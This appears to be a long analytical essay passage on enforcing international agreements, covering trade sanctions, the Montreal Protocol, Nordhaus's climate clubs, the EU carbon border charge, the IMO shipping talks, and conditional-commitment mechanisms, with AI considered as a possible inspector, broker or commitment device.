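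An inspector that reveals very little has a precedent in arms control. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections at any time and in any place to verify a ban on intermediate-range nuclear missiles. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realised that they couldn't accept Soviet inspectors on those terms either. In the second round of talks, American negotiators proposed intrusive inspections at a single missile factory, with a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving it was of the banned type but reveal nothing about the design of permitted ones. The two countries signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 1987. Soviet leaders had also concluded by then that inspections would do more to embarrass their generals than to weaken their forces, so the sensor doesn't fully explain the agreement.

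An AI inspector might do for documents, computer records and interviews what the sensor did for missiles. It could have helped Britain between the wars by reporting that British forces were below an agreed ceiling without revealing how far below. Iraq would have been much harder, because Saddam would have had to let the system examine his palaces and bodyguards and trust that the CIA could not infiltrate it, even though the CIA had infiltrated the inspection teams.

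According to Coe and Vaynman, a state must believe that a third-party inspector will report any cheating it finds and that the rival cannot infiltrate the inspector. Software that both sides can examine may be easier to trust than a foreign official. But the weaker side would know that a rival with better hackers and chip makers had an advantage.

Verdicts can also leak sensitive information. Daley, who writes about monitoring the computers that train AI models, warns that a rival may learn a lot by combining a series of simple reports with satellite pictures, electricity use and other information. AI makes such inferences easier, and a rival can store today's reports to analyse later with better systems. Better monitoring could therefore make a state less willing to accept monitoring. Daley suggests that both sides test in advance how much a system reveals, including under repeated questioning,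 but he thinks some leakage is unavoidable.

False alarms are another problem. Coe and Vaynman assume that monitoring sometimes misses a violation but never accuses an innocent party. They note that frequent false accusations would make a deal harder to sustain, because a state that might be punished anyway has less reason to comply. An AI auditor could make false accusations if it misread a document or accepted one that a third country had forged.

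Governments may not want an impartial verdict on compliance. The Kyoto Protocol's designers tried to keep politics out of compliance by relying on fixed rules and supposedly neutral experts. *The Desirability of Depoliticization* (Huggins, 2015) concludes that they only partly succeeded.

Daley's example from 1963 suggests why politics is so hard to remove. The United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests, but instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake. The United States wanted seven inspections a year, and the Soviet Union offered three. Each number reflected a political judgement about how much doubt, or how much spying, a government would tolerate. The two countries never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

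## When do trade sanctions hold a treaty together?

Trading partners can put pressure on a government that openly stays out of a treaty by taxing or refusing its goods until it joins. Better inspection has no effect on such a government. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, contained a threat of trade restrictions, and every country in the United Nations eventually joined. But since 2025 the United States has used similar threats to stop other countries from adopting a climate rule for ships.

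### Adding a penalty to the model

In the earlier example, only three of the 100 countries join, because a country that stays out saves the 2.5 that a cut costs and loses only the benefit of 1 it would get from its own cut, a net gain of 1.5.

Now suppose that members restrict trade with outsiders, and that each outsider's loss equals 3 times the share of countries inside the treaty. The loss grows with membership because outsiders lose a larger market as more countries join.

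| Countries already inside | What an outsider saves by not cutting | What it loses in trade | Its better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.09 | Stay out |
| 30 | 1.5 | 0.90 | Stay out |
| 49 | 1.5 | 1.47 | Stay out |
| 50 | 1.5 | 1.50 | Equal, so it joins |
| 80 | 1.5 | 2.40 | Join |
| 99 | 1.5 | 2.97 | Join |

If fewer than 50 countries join, the treaty falls back to three members, but if at least 50 join, everyone does. Once all 100 are in, each gains 97.5, and a country that left would save 1.5 but lose 2.97. No country is actually sanctioned, because none is left outside the treaty.

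The penalty has to grow with the cost of the cuts. If a cut cost 4.5 instead of 2.5, an outsider would save 3.5, but even 99 members could impose a penalty of only 2.97. Full participation would therefore be unstable.

Barrett found a similar result in 1997 with a richer model, in which companies sell in one another's countries and members ban trade with outsiders. He later explained that such sanctions make joining resemble a coordination game, since each country wants to join if enough others do, although the decision to pollute is still a prisoner's dilemma.

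Trade sanctions are less dependable when countries differ. *Forging a Global Environmental Agreement through Trade Sanctions on Free Riders?* (Eichner and Pethig, 2015) models two groups of countries that differ in their demand for fuel and in the damage they suffer from pollution. An embargo on free riders makes a global treaty stable in some simulations, but in others it is unnecessary, ineffective or counterproductive.

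### Would members carry out the threat?

A trade ban usually hurts both sides. Members that stop buying an outsider's cheap steel have to pay more for steel, so the outsider may doubt that they will impose the ban. Barrett points out that a sanction must be severe to work, but that more severe threats tend to be less believable.

Leakage, the movement of polluting factories to countries outside the treaty, makes free riding worse, but it can also make the threat of a trade ban believable by giving members their own reason to carry it out. Suppose 99 countries are in the treaty and one is out. Trade with the outsider is worth 0.02 to each member, but it also lets factories move there, which adds 0.05 units of pollution and costs each member 0.05. Each member therefore gains 0.03 by closing its market. If the trade were worth 0.2, a ban would cost each member 0.15, and the outsider could reasonably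 expect them to keep buying.

In a dispute over steel, a believable threat worked. The United States imposed tariffs on imported steel in 2002, and the World Trade Organization (WTO) ruled against them. WTO rules allowed the European Union (EU) to respond with tariffs of its own. The EU chose politically sensitive products such as citrus fruit from Florida, a state that both parties hoped to win in the 2004 presidential election. President Bush lifted the steel tariffs in December 2003, before the European ones took effect.

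Kyoto's penalties were much weaker. A country that broke its limit had to carry out the extra 30% cut itself, and it could demand a generous limit for the next period to offset this. Other members could punish it only by barring it from trading emission permits. But barring a large seller would have raised the price of permits for buyers, and barring a large buyer would have lowered it for sellers. Either would have hurt some of the countries that had kept their promises, so Barrett doubts that they would have agreed to act.

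### The Montreal Protocol

By the middle of the twentieth century, manufacturers were using chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans. In the 1970s scientists began to suspect that these chemicals were destroying the ozone layer, which filters out radiation that causes skin cancer and cataracts. According to the Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* (2024), governments signed a framework convention in 1985 that required cooperation but no cuts. Two years later they agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which required cuts.

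The protocol could come into force only after ratification by at least 11 countries that together accounted for at least two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals in 1986. It came into force in January 1989. Because of the ratification rule, members controlled most of the market from the start, so any country that stayed out stood to lose substantial trade.

The treaty bans trade between members and outsiders in the chemicals and in products that contain them. A country outside the treaty could not sell CFC refrigerators to members or buy CFCs from them. The negotiators also planned to ban trade in goods made with the chemicals but no longer containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFCs. Experts decided this further ban was not feasible, and members never adopted it.

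The treaty limits each country's production and its consumption, defined as production plus imports minus exports. A member therefore can't comply by closing its own CFC factory and importing CFCs instead. Developing countries had easier limits at first but had to reach the same end point as rich ones.

In 1990 the members agreed to set up a Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries pay poorer ones' extra costs of complying. Contributions had reached $5 billion by November 2023. India had worried about becoming dependent on foreign technology. The Stimson Center considers the offer of money and technology critical in persuading more countries to join. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

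According to Barrett, the members never had to impose the trade restrictions on outsiders, because the threat was enough. The threat has to cover members too, since a country could otherwise avoid the penalty by joining and then ignoring the rules. When Russia, a member, was about to miss its deadline in the mid-1990s, the others hinted that they would restrict its trade, and it eventually complied. Russia also received foreign money to close its CFC factories, so the threat may not have been the only reason.

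By 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified the Montreal Protocol, and scientists expect the ozone layer to recover by the middle of this century. Many of the banned chemicals also warm the planet. Barrett cites a 2007 estimate that the protocol had already cut greenhouse gas emissions by four times as much as Kyoto aimed to.

### How much did the sanctions contribute?

The ozone problem was unusually easy to solve, and that may explain more of the success than the sanctions do. In the late 1980s the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that complying would cost the United States about $21 billion, and that the benefits to Americans, mostly from avoided skin cancer deaths, would be more than $1 trillion even if no other country acted. The United States therefore did not need the threat of sanctions to comply.

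Industry also came to support the treaty. Only about 15 manufacturers made the chemicals, and they were well placed to develop and sell substitutes. Once they saw that controls were inevitable, they began to look for alternatives, and the treaty created a market for these as it closed the market for the old chemicals. This explanation fits the studies that Finus cites, which found that countries' early cuts were close to what they would have chosen anyway.

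The case for the sanctions is stronger for countries with less to gain. A country that cared little about skin cancer could have attracted CFC factories from the countries that were closing them, and the trade ban made this a bad investment. Yet the ban was in the treaty from 1987, and China and India joined only after the members had agreed on the fund, so the threat alone apparently wasn't enough for them. Because the ban, the money and the substitutes arrived within a few years of each other, nobody can say exactly how much each contributed.

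### Nordhaus's climate club

Climate change is a harder test, because cutting emissions is expensive. *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus 2015) examines whether trade penalties could work anyway. Each member of the proposed club would impose a minimum price on carbon dioxide, perhaps $25 a ton, through a tax or a permit system. Members would also charge the same percentage tariff on all imports from outsiders, regardless of how much carbon was released in producing them.

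Nordhaus wants this tariff to make countries join. A tariff based on the carbon in each product looks less crude, and it protects members' industries and reduces leakage, but he thinks it is too narrow to make countries join. For example, the United States exports less than 1% of its electricity, so a charge on the carbon in its exports would hardly affect its coal-fired power stations.

His model divides the world into 15 regions, some of them single countries, and uses data for 2011. The table shows his example of the choice the United States faces when all other rich countries have joined and the carbon price is $25. The figures are net benefits in billions of dollars a year.

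| Tariff on outsiders | United States joins | United States stays out | Advantage of joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.2 | 7.0 | −8.2 |
| 4% | 35.5 | −8.6 | 44.1 |

Without a tariff, the United States does better outside the treaty, because joining would cost it $11.6 billion more in emission cuts but spare it only $3.4 billion more in damage. With the tariff, it loses $15.6 billion in trade by staying out and gains $36.7 billion by joining.

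Most of the change therefore comes from taxing other outsiders, and this gain would disappear if everyone joined. The cost of leaving would then keep the United States in. Nordhaus estimates this cost at $10 billion a year with a 2% tariff, only slightly more than the $8.2 billion the country would save by leaving.

Members gain from the tariff because a large importer that taxes foreign goods can push foreign sellers to lower their prices. This makes the threat of punishment credible, because members would want to carry it out. In the model, members gain as long as the tariffs are fairly low.

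Nordhaus ran the model with four carbon prices and 11 tariff rates, from zero to 10%. In each case he set the carbon price equal to the worldwide damage from a ton of emissions. No region joins without a tariff. With one, the number that join depends mainly on how high the club's carbon price is.

| Carbon price | Cut in emissions if all join | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $12.50 | 9% | Tariffs of 3% or more capture the full gain from cooperation |
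| $25 | 18% | Tariffs of 3% or more capture the full gain from cooperation |
| $50 | 36% | Tariffs of 5% or more capture nearly all of it |
| $100 | 72% | Some regions stay out even at 10%, and lower tariffs achieve very little |

When the club aims for a carbon price of $100, cutting emissions is so expensive that most regions prefer to pay the tariff. The club then has few members, so its tariff does little harm to outsiders, which gives them even less reason to join. With medium tariffs, the average global carbon price is lower when the club aims for $100 than when it aims for $50.

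This limit matters more now than it did in 2015. Nordhaus's central estimate of the damage from a ton of carbon dioxide was $24, but in 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency put it at about $190. If the higher figure is right, the carbon price the world needs is in the range where the club fails.

The model's assumptions about how a club would start are also optimistic. Nordhaus counts a club as stable only if no group of regions would gain by joining or leaving together. In the example with 100 countries, this rules out the treaty of three, because the other 97 would all gain if they joined together. But if each government decides separately, it will wait for about 50 others to join first. Nordhaus accepts that he has no clear answer to how a club would start.

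### Retaliation, trade law and fairness

Nordhaus also assumes that outsiders do not retaliate. They would have good reason to, because tariffs can profit them for the same reason they profit members. Suppose that in the example with 100 countries, outsiders impose the same penalty on members, so that each member loses 3 times the share of countries outside. The tipping point then rises from 50 to 75 countries. Full participation is still stable, but much harder to reach.

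Trade law is another obstacle. WTO rules generally forbid members to discriminate between one another, and Barrett thinks Montreal's trade ban clearly violates them, although nobody had complained when he wrote in 1999. Nordhaus would amend international trade law to allow his tariff and forbid retaliation against it. But the amendment would need the consent of many of the countries the tariff is meant to pressure. Asking them to give up their defences against the tariff in advance is much like asking them to join the agreement.

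The fairness objection is about who should pay. Barrett argues that sanctions are acceptable against free riders, but not against countries that have little interest in the problem and would lose by helping to solve it. The Montreal Protocol addressed this with a fund that paid poorer countries' costs of complying. Nordhaus would exempt the poorest countries until they reached middle-income status, but his club makes no payments between members.

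In his model, South Africa joins in only 45% of the cases with a tariff, compared with 88% for Canada. South Africa's economy depends heavily on coal, so it must either make expensive cuts or accept a penalty on its exports. A club could therefore cost the most for some of the countries least able to pay. Barrett warns that using blunt sanctions to enforce an unfair agreement might start a trade war.

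### Europe's carbon border charge

The European Union now has the kind of tariff that Nordhaus thought too narrow. Its Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM) applies the EU's own carbon price to imports of iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity. The EU began collecting data on these imports in 2023 and is phasing in the charge, which applies to goods imported since 1 January 2026.

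A foreign government can keep some of the money by charging for carbon itself, because the EU deducts any carbon price already paid abroad. Suppose making a tonne of steel releases two tonnes of carbon dioxide and the EU's carbon price is €80. Once the charge is fully in force, the importer owes €160. If the exporting country charges its steelmakers €20 for each tonne of carbon dioxide, it collects €40 and the EU collects €120. The total charge on the steel is the same either way, so the exporting country's government has an incentive to collect part of it.

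India seems to be responding to this incentive. IANS's *India must strengthen carbon markets as EU CBAM reshapes trade* (2026) reports that the government wants the EU to recognise India's new carbon trading scheme and to accept Indian inspectors' figures. In October 2026 the two sides agreed to cooperate on carbon pricing and monitoring, according to Webindia123's *India-EU discuss carbon markets, CBAM implementation and technical cooperation* (2026).

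The charge has also caused resentment. India and South Africa have repeatedly objected that the EU imposed it without their agreement. The Sustainable Global Supply Chains Report's *The EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM)* (2026) describes how the dispute flared up at the UN climate conference in Brazil in November 2025. Many developing countries think the charge limits their chance to industrialise. The report adds that countries with cheap renewable power might gain an advantage by selling low-carbon goods to Europe.

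Proving how much carbon a product contains can itself be a burden for small companies. *EU's carbon rules enter implementation phase, putting Indian MSMEs under pressure* (Das, 2026) describes Indian steel exporters struggling with compliance costs and weaker European demand.

China may resist more directly. The EU has proposed extending the charge to 417 more products from 2028. Yicai Global's *China Seeks Public Feedback on Impact of EU Expansion of Carbon Border* (2026) reports that in early December 2026 China's commerce ministry asked the public whether the charge violates international trade rules and what it costs Chinese companies. The consultation could lead to a legal complaint or countermeasures.

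The early evidence suggests that a border charge can encourage other countries to put a price on carbon, at least for goods they export to Europe. The charge does not reward them for joining a treaty, and a country that sells little steel or cement to the EU can ignore it.

### Sanctions against joining

Shipping produces about 3% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that writes the rules for ships, drew up the Net-Zero Framework to reduce them. *Who Gets to Tax the Seas?* (Zaritsky and Patrick, 2026) explains how the plan would work. Large ships would have to meet two clean-fuel standards that become stricter every year. A ship that missed the higher standard would pay a fee into an international fund, and one that also missed the lower standard would pay more. The fund would reward the cleanest ships and compensate poorer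 countries.

The framework has two useful features in common with the Montreal Protocol. It has a fund, and its members can close a market to outsiders. Under the existing IMO treaty on pollution, members' ports apply the rules to every ship that calls, including those registered in countries outside the treaty. A shipowner therefore can't escape the rules by registering the ship in another country, unless it avoids members' ports altogether.

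However, the strongest threats came from an opponent. In April 2025 the United States left the talks and warned of "reciprocal measures" against governments that supported the plan. Sixty-three countries voted for it anyway. American officials repeated the threat in August, and in October they specified port fees, visa restrictions, sanctions and limits on access to American ports, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *Net Zero Framework for International Shipping Postponed for One Year* (2025).

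A week later, the IMO met to adopt the framework, but delegates voted 57 to 49 for a Saudi proposal to postpone the decision for a year. At least 14 of the 63 countries that had supported the plan in April therefore did not vote against the delay, and Argus Media's *IMO meeting fails to adopt GHG pricing* (2025) reports that some voted for it.

Even if the supporters had won the vote, opponents might have overturned the decision. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework* (2025) explains that countries with more than half of the world's registered tonnage can do this by objecting in writing. Renewable Matter's *United States halted the adoption of the net zero framework* cites a Lloyd's List report that countries with well over half of the tonnage had changed their position since April.

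The model can also include this kind of threat. Suppose a powerful outsider will impose a loss of 0.6 on every country that joins. Staying out now saves 2.1 instead of 1.5, so the tipping point rises from 50 to 70. A treaty with 75 members could survive this. But if the outsider persuaded five of them to leave, each of the remaining 70 would save 2.1 by leaving and lose only 2.07 in trade, so the treaty would start to unravel. An opponent therefore needs to frighten only enough members to start this unraveling.

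American pressure may not be the whole explanation. Oil producers such as Saudi Arabia had their own reasons to oppose the plan, and Greece, Cyprus and Malta, with their large merchant fleets, were reluctant to support the EU's position. The threats of April 2025 failed to prevent the first vote. But the more detailed threats came just before many governments changed their minds, and the US government claims credit. In the State Department statement *U.S. Coalition Fractures Support For The IMO Global Carbon Tax*, Pigott (2026) said American diplomacy had forced the IMO to consider alternatives without the charge.

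Zaritsky and Patrick report that the cost to the United States would have been small, about $15 per American a year by 2030. They think Washington objects mainly to a tax it would neither collect nor spend. A better estimate of costs and benefits would not have settled that disagreement.

When the IMO met again in the first week of December 2026, it approved the outline of a compromise instead of adopting the framework. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) describes the outline as weaker than the framework in several respects. It replaces the two standards with one, which would split into two at an unspecified later date. It also lets shipping companies meet their targets by investing in clean projects and earning a return, an idea from a group including Saudi Arabia and Iraq. Carbon Brief points out that companies could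 in effect profit from missing their targets.

Talks on the new text are due to resume in April 2027. Gao (2026), in *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*, reports that the rules would now take effect in 2029, two years later than planned, and that ships would have to comply from 2030. IMO head Arsenio Dominguez defended the decision not to hold a vote, saying that a forced decision would have made later work on the rules harder. As in the earlier models, the supporters are giving up depth to keep more countries in.

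### What could an AI broker add?

Barrett thought it practically impossible to work out the emissions behind every traded product, because two identical steel beams can come from factories with very different sources of power. AI systems could make this much easier by combining factory records, electricity data and shipping documents. They might also prepare a small exporter's carbon accounts cheaply, which would address one complaint about Europe's charge. A border charge covering thousands of products would then be more practical, though still far narrower than a tariff on everything.

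Tracing goods would help members enforce a trade ban, because an outsider can send its steel through a member country and relabel it. Companies can also break the rules without their government's approval. In 2018 scientists reported an unexpected rise in emissions of CFC-11, a banned ozone-destroying chemical, and the Environmental Investigation Agency, a British campaign group, traced them to illegal production and use in China. Software that searched for suspicious shipments might catch such violations sooner.

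An AI broker could also help design the penalty. Even with only 15 regions, Nordhaus's club has 32,768 possible combinations of members. With 190 countries, the number has 58 digits, so nobody can check every combination. An AI system could look for a tariff high enough to persuade outsiders to join and low enough that members would actually impose it. Researchers have already put AI agents into simulated climate clubs.

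A broker may be most useful in getting countries past the tipping point together. If sanctions have turned joining into a coordination game, 50 governments may all be willing to join as long as the others do. A broker that could confidentially establish this and convince each government of it would remove a real obstacle.

An AI system that can work out which countries a club needs could also help its opponents work out which five would make it collapse if they left, and which of those countries' exports are most vulnerable. The EU had to understand American politics to choose Florida oranges as a target, and a capable system could now do that kind of analysis for every country at once.

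A broker can recommend a 4% tariff, but only a government with a large market can impose one that hurts exporters. The United States, the EU and China have the largest markets, so their governments largely decide whether trade sanctions help a treaty or prevent it. For AI developers, the closest equivalent to market access may be the supply of advanced chips, which governments also control.

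## Can binding conditional promises get full participation?

A government without a large market can still put pressure on others by making its own cuts depend on theirs. In the example with 100 countries, each country's cut costs it 2.5 and is worth 1 to every country, itself included. Suppose each country promises to cut only if all the others do. If everyone keeps that promise, each gains 97.5, but a country that leaves ends the deal and gains nothing. All 100 therefore join, without tariffs or a world government.

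But if one country refuses, the other 99 would each gain 96.5 by going ahead without it, so they have good reason to drop the condition. A country that expects them to do so will refuse, because it would then gain 99, which is 1.5 more than it would gain by joining. The same reasoning applies to each further country until only the stable treaty of three is left.

Most of the help people expect from AI brokers would improve the talks but wouldn't solve this problem. Software that stopped the 99 from dropping their condition would change the options available in the game, so binding promises are the strongest case for AI.

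### Minimum participation rules

Treaties already contain a simple conditional promise, the minimum participation rule. *The Endogenous Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* (McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund, 2011) reports that almost all international environmental treaties have one. A convention on the north-east Atlantic needed ratification by all 13 of its parties to take effect. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty needed only the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and 40 other countries. Kyoto and Montreal also set their thresholds well below full participation.

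Identical countries should choose a higher threshold. In the model that McEvoy and colleagues use, players vote on the threshold before they know who will join, and each assumes it is as likely as the others to become a member. With 100 countries and a threshold of 60, each country would expect to gain 58.5, which is the benefit of 60 cuts minus a 60% chance of bearing the 2.5 cost of making one. With a threshold of 100, it would expect to gain 97.5. Everyone therefore votes for 100 and then joins, as long as nobody can change the rule afterwards.

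Real governments often know in advance that they are unlikely to join. Suppose one of the 100 countries would have to pay 120 for its cut. It would be 20 worse off under a treaty with all 100 members than under no treaty, so it would oppose a threshold of 100. But it would welcome a threshold of 99, since it could then benefit from the other countries' cuts without making its own. *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Treaties* (Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice, 2003) models countries that first set the threshold and then decide whether to sign. In the model, only some of them join, which helps explain why states that don't intend to sign still agree to the rule.

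In a survey of climate negotiators, *Minimum Participation Rules in International Environmental Agreements* (2016) found that small countries with little bargaining power tended to prefer high membership thresholds. They may fear being bound by a treaty that the big emitters haven't joined.

Barrett points out that most treaties end up with more members than their minimum participation rules require. Such a rule can't keep the extra members in, because a treaty that needs 55 members and has 80 will survive if one leaves. He suggests that most of these rules help countries coordinate but do little to deter free riding. They let a government ratify early, knowing that it won't be acting almost alone.

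In lab experiments, people are more willing than the theory predicts to block a deal that lets others free ride. The groups McEvoy and colleagues studied usually formed a coalition when everyone's contribution was needed. When half the group was enough, a coalition of that size formed in only 23% of trials, and a wasteful coalition of everyone formed in 18%. McEvoy's *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements* reports that players often deliberately blocked profitable coalitions that left some people out. If governments felt the same resentment of free riders, their threat to stop cutting would be more believable than the model implies.

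### The Conditional Commitment Mechanism

In *Improving International Climate Policy via Mutually Conditional Binding Commitments (Track 2)*, Heitzig, Oechssler and colleagues (2023) propose a more flexible version called the Conditional Commitment Mechanism. Each country passes a law stating how much it will cut emissions, depending on how much others cut. A fixed rule then determines the largest set of cuts that satisfies every law, and those cuts become binding without a treaty.

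In their example, which uses invented figures, country A offers one tonne of cuts for every two tonnes cut worldwide, up to 10 billion tonnes a year. Countries B, C and D later pass laws offering 8 billion tonnes each if the world total reaches at least 30 billion. The four offers total 34 billion, so all four laws take effect. If B then repealed its law, the others could reach only 26 billion. C and D would no longer have to cut, and A would have nothing left to match.

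The model for this proposal is the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact in the United States. A candidate needs 270 of the 538 electoral votes to become president, and most states give all of theirs to the winner in that state. States in the compact have passed laws to give their votes to the winner of the national popular vote instead, but these laws take effect only once the members have at least 270 votes between them. By 2024, seventeen years after Maryland became the first state to join, the members had 209.

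The compact is easier to make work than a climate treaty. States with 270 electoral votes can decide the election by themselves, so the other states cannot weaken the result by staying out.

Countries can also use the mechanism to trade different kinds of promises. *Provision of Public Goods via Unilateral but Mutually Conditional Commitments* (Heitzig, 2025) shows how it could have produced the deal that seven rich countries reached at their 1978 summit in Bonn. The United States would have promised to reduce its oil imports if France accepted tariff cuts. France would have promised to accept them if Germany stimulated its economy, and Germany would have promised to do that if Britain cut tariffs. Britain's promise would have depended on Japan, Japan's on Canada, and Canada's on the United States, which closes the circle. An AI broker could search for such circles among many more countries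 and put their offers into comparable units.

Heitzig proves that the mechanism can sustain any outcome that leaves each country at least as well off as it would be with no deal. These outcomes include full cooperation, weak deals and no deal at all. He also proves that the outcomes that would survive even if groups of countries changed their promises together are those that no group could improve on by acting alone.

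In the example with 100 countries, this stricter test rules out every outcome in which fewer than 98 countries cut. If only 97 cut, each of the three free riders would gain 97, and all 100 countries would do better by cutting together. But if 98 cut, the two free riders would gain 98 each and have no reason to join. The mechanism can therefore achieve nearly as much as full cooperation would, but it doesn't guarantee that everyone takes part or determine which countries stay out.

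Oechssler (2026), in *Solving Dilemma Games with Evolving Conditional Commitments*, studies a version for repeated talks. In each round, every country makes two conditional offers, one that preserves the current deal and one that proposes something better, so it can suggest improvements without risking what it already has. He proves that the process eventually reaches an outcome where no country can do better without another doing worse, even if no country knows what the others want. He assumes that countries expect the others to repeat their last offers.

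Oechssler reports that a similar mechanism has worked in experiments with groups of up to 15 people. A related scheme raised more than €60,000 for Ukraine. A donor who entered 50 would give €50 if at least 50 people promised €50 or more.

The mechanism did less well in simulations with AI agents. Heitzig and colleagues trained agents to use it in a very simple two-country game, and the agents achieved only about half of the possible gain from cooperation. The team attributes this to the training method it had to use.

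### How long does a promise have to hold?

A parliament can repeal the kind of law that Heitzig and colleagues propose. They see this partly as an advantage, because a country in a recession could reduce its offer and everyone else's obligations would adjust automatically. They also suggest that citizens could sue a government for breaking its own law. But they accept that the mechanism may need monitoring and sanctions if the laws are not very binding. Their simulations assume that everyone complies.

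But a promise doesn't have to last forever to deter free riding. Suppose the gains in the example are yearly and one of the 100 countries leaves. All cuts stop for a year while the other 99 change their laws, and then they resume cutting without it. The country that left loses 97.5 in the first year and gains an extra 1.5 in every later year, so it needs 65 years to make up the loss.

If the others could rearrange the deal in a day, it would need only 65 days. An AI broker that made renegotiation quicker would therefore weaken the threat that holds the deal together. The National Popular Vote compact deliberately delays withdrawals when leaving would be most tempting. A state that withdraws in the last six months of a presidential term stays bound until the next president has been chosen.

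Climate policy is less suited to such threats than the example suggests. A country that has closed its coal plants is unlikely to reopen them for a year just to punish another country.

### Programs that read each other

AI agents could make conditional promises more directly if each could read the other's code. In 2004 the game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced program equilibrium, in which players submit computer programs that can read each other's code before choosing the players' moves.

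The prisoner's dilemma in *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how binding conditional promises work. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Suppose each player submits a program with this instruction: "If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate. Otherwise, defect." The programs match, so both cooperate and each player gets 2.

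If a player submits any other program, the opponent's program defects. The player then gets 1 if the new program defects and 0 if it cooperates, so neither player gains by switching. The game has only one round, and no court has to enforce anything.

This program is fragile because an extra space in one copy would make both defect. Later researchers designed programs that try to prove how the other program will behave instead of comparing the text. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium too, since neither player gains by switching if both submit programs that always defect.

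Heitzig and colleagues note that their mechanism can be understood as a program equilibrium in which the programs are conditional promises. In either case, each side must know that the program it reads is the one that will run, and neither side may replace its program after reading the other's. The sealed hardware described earlier could help prove that the program is the one that will run.

### Mediators that make the move

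In 2009 Dov Monderer and Tennenholtz analysed a different arrangement, in which players can let a mediator choose for them. The mediator cannot force anyone to use it or fine anyone. It follows a rule that everyone knows in advance. In the prisoner's dilemma, the rule might be to cooperate on behalf of both players if both delegate, and to defect on behalf of a player who delegates alone. The table shows one player's payoff.

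| Own choice | The other delegates | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegate | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Cooperate | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Defect | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Delegating is never worse than defecting, and it is better if the other player delegates too. A cautious player can therefore delegate without having to trust the other. (Researchers have also tested such mediators with language models.)

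The same method works for 100 countries if the mediator cuts emissions on behalf of everyone when all 100 delegate, and otherwise pollutes on behalf of those that did. A country risks nothing by delegating and may gain 97.5. A mediator that cut emissions for whichever countries had delegated would bring back free riding. But if one country refused, the other 99 would want to switch to such a mediator, so the arrangement works only if they can't.

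### What can software hold?

Oechssler mentions refundable deposits and smart contracts as ways to bind people on a small scale. A smart contract is a program that transfers digital money automatically when certain conditions are met. It usually runs on a blockchain, a record kept on many computers, so it is hard for any single government to reverse a payment.

A fairly small deposit could keep a member from leaving. If the other 99 countries continue to cut, a country gains 1.5 a year by leaving, so it stays if it would lose slightly more than that from its deposit. But a country won't agree to pay the deposit if it expects the others to go ahead without it.

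The 99 could also use deposits to make their threat to stop cutting more believable. Each would lose its deposit if it made its cuts while another country stayed out. Each deposit would have to exceed 96.5, nearly as much as a country can hope to gain from the whole treaty. Somebody outside the group would have to keep the forfeited money, because members would hardly mind paying it to one another.

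Governments can interfere with deposits in ways that private companies usually can't. A government can pass a law to take back money held at home, while money held abroad depends on the host government's goodwill. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, for example, Western governments froze about $300 billion of the reserves of Russia's central bank. A blockchain might protect deposits better against seizure, but a smart contract can't observe whether a coal plant has closed. Somebody has to report that, and a government that stands to lose its deposit has a reason to corrupt the report.

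Software has much less control over factories and armies than over digital money, because people can disconnect factories and armies from it. If an AI system ran a country's power stations under a treaty, the government could send engineers to restore manual control, and the police would protect the engineers. A government could also switch off a system that made decisions for its army, or give the soldiers different orders.

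The strength of a promise about a factory therefore depends on what the government would lose by breaking it. In the example with ten countries, each gained $7 billion by polluting. If that were a yearly gain, a ten-year promise would need a deposit of about $70 billion at the start, and the software could release $7 billion after each year of compliance. Countries with large debts might be unable to raise the money.

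Thiessen and colleagues rely on domestic law and organised voters, which are more familiar ways to hold governments to a deal. They propose negotiation software that collects each country's priorities privately and looks for a package that benefits everyone. All the governments would then put the package into effect at the same time. Acting simultaneously removes the fear of going first, but a government may still be tempted to let the others act without it.

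### Committing to stay out

A country could use the same tools to refuse more convincingly. Suppose one of the 100 writes a ban on joining into its constitution before the others have fixed their own rule. The other 99 can't get it to join, so they do best to go ahead without it, and the country that refused gains 99 instead of 97.5.

Every country would like to be the first to commit to staying out, so better tools for making binding commitments could start a race. If 97 countries committed to staying out, the remaining three would still cut and each of the 97 would gain 3, but if 98 committed, nobody would cut. Too many countries could easily commit if AI systems made these commitments within seconds, before any country could see what the others had done.

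A rule that requires every country to join also lets each one demand concessions for joining. If 99 countries have joined and nothing happens without the hundredth, the last country's signature is worth 97.5 to each of them, or 9,652.5 in all. Russia was in a similar position after the United States rejected the Kyoto Protocol. In May 2004 the European Union agreed to terms for Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization, and President Putin said this would help speed up ratification. Russia ratified later that year.

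A country can also make the deal fail without wanting anything in return, for instance if its government falls before parliament votes. If each of the 100 countries had a 1% chance of failing to ratify, independently of the others, the chance that all of them ratify would be only 37%.

### Softer conditions

Setting the threshold below 100 makes the deal less fragile. With a threshold of 90, up to ten countries can stay out, but every country would like to be one of the ten. If exactly 90 join, every member is needed again. But if a member dropped out, an outsider would gain 87.5 by taking its place, which gives the deal some protection.

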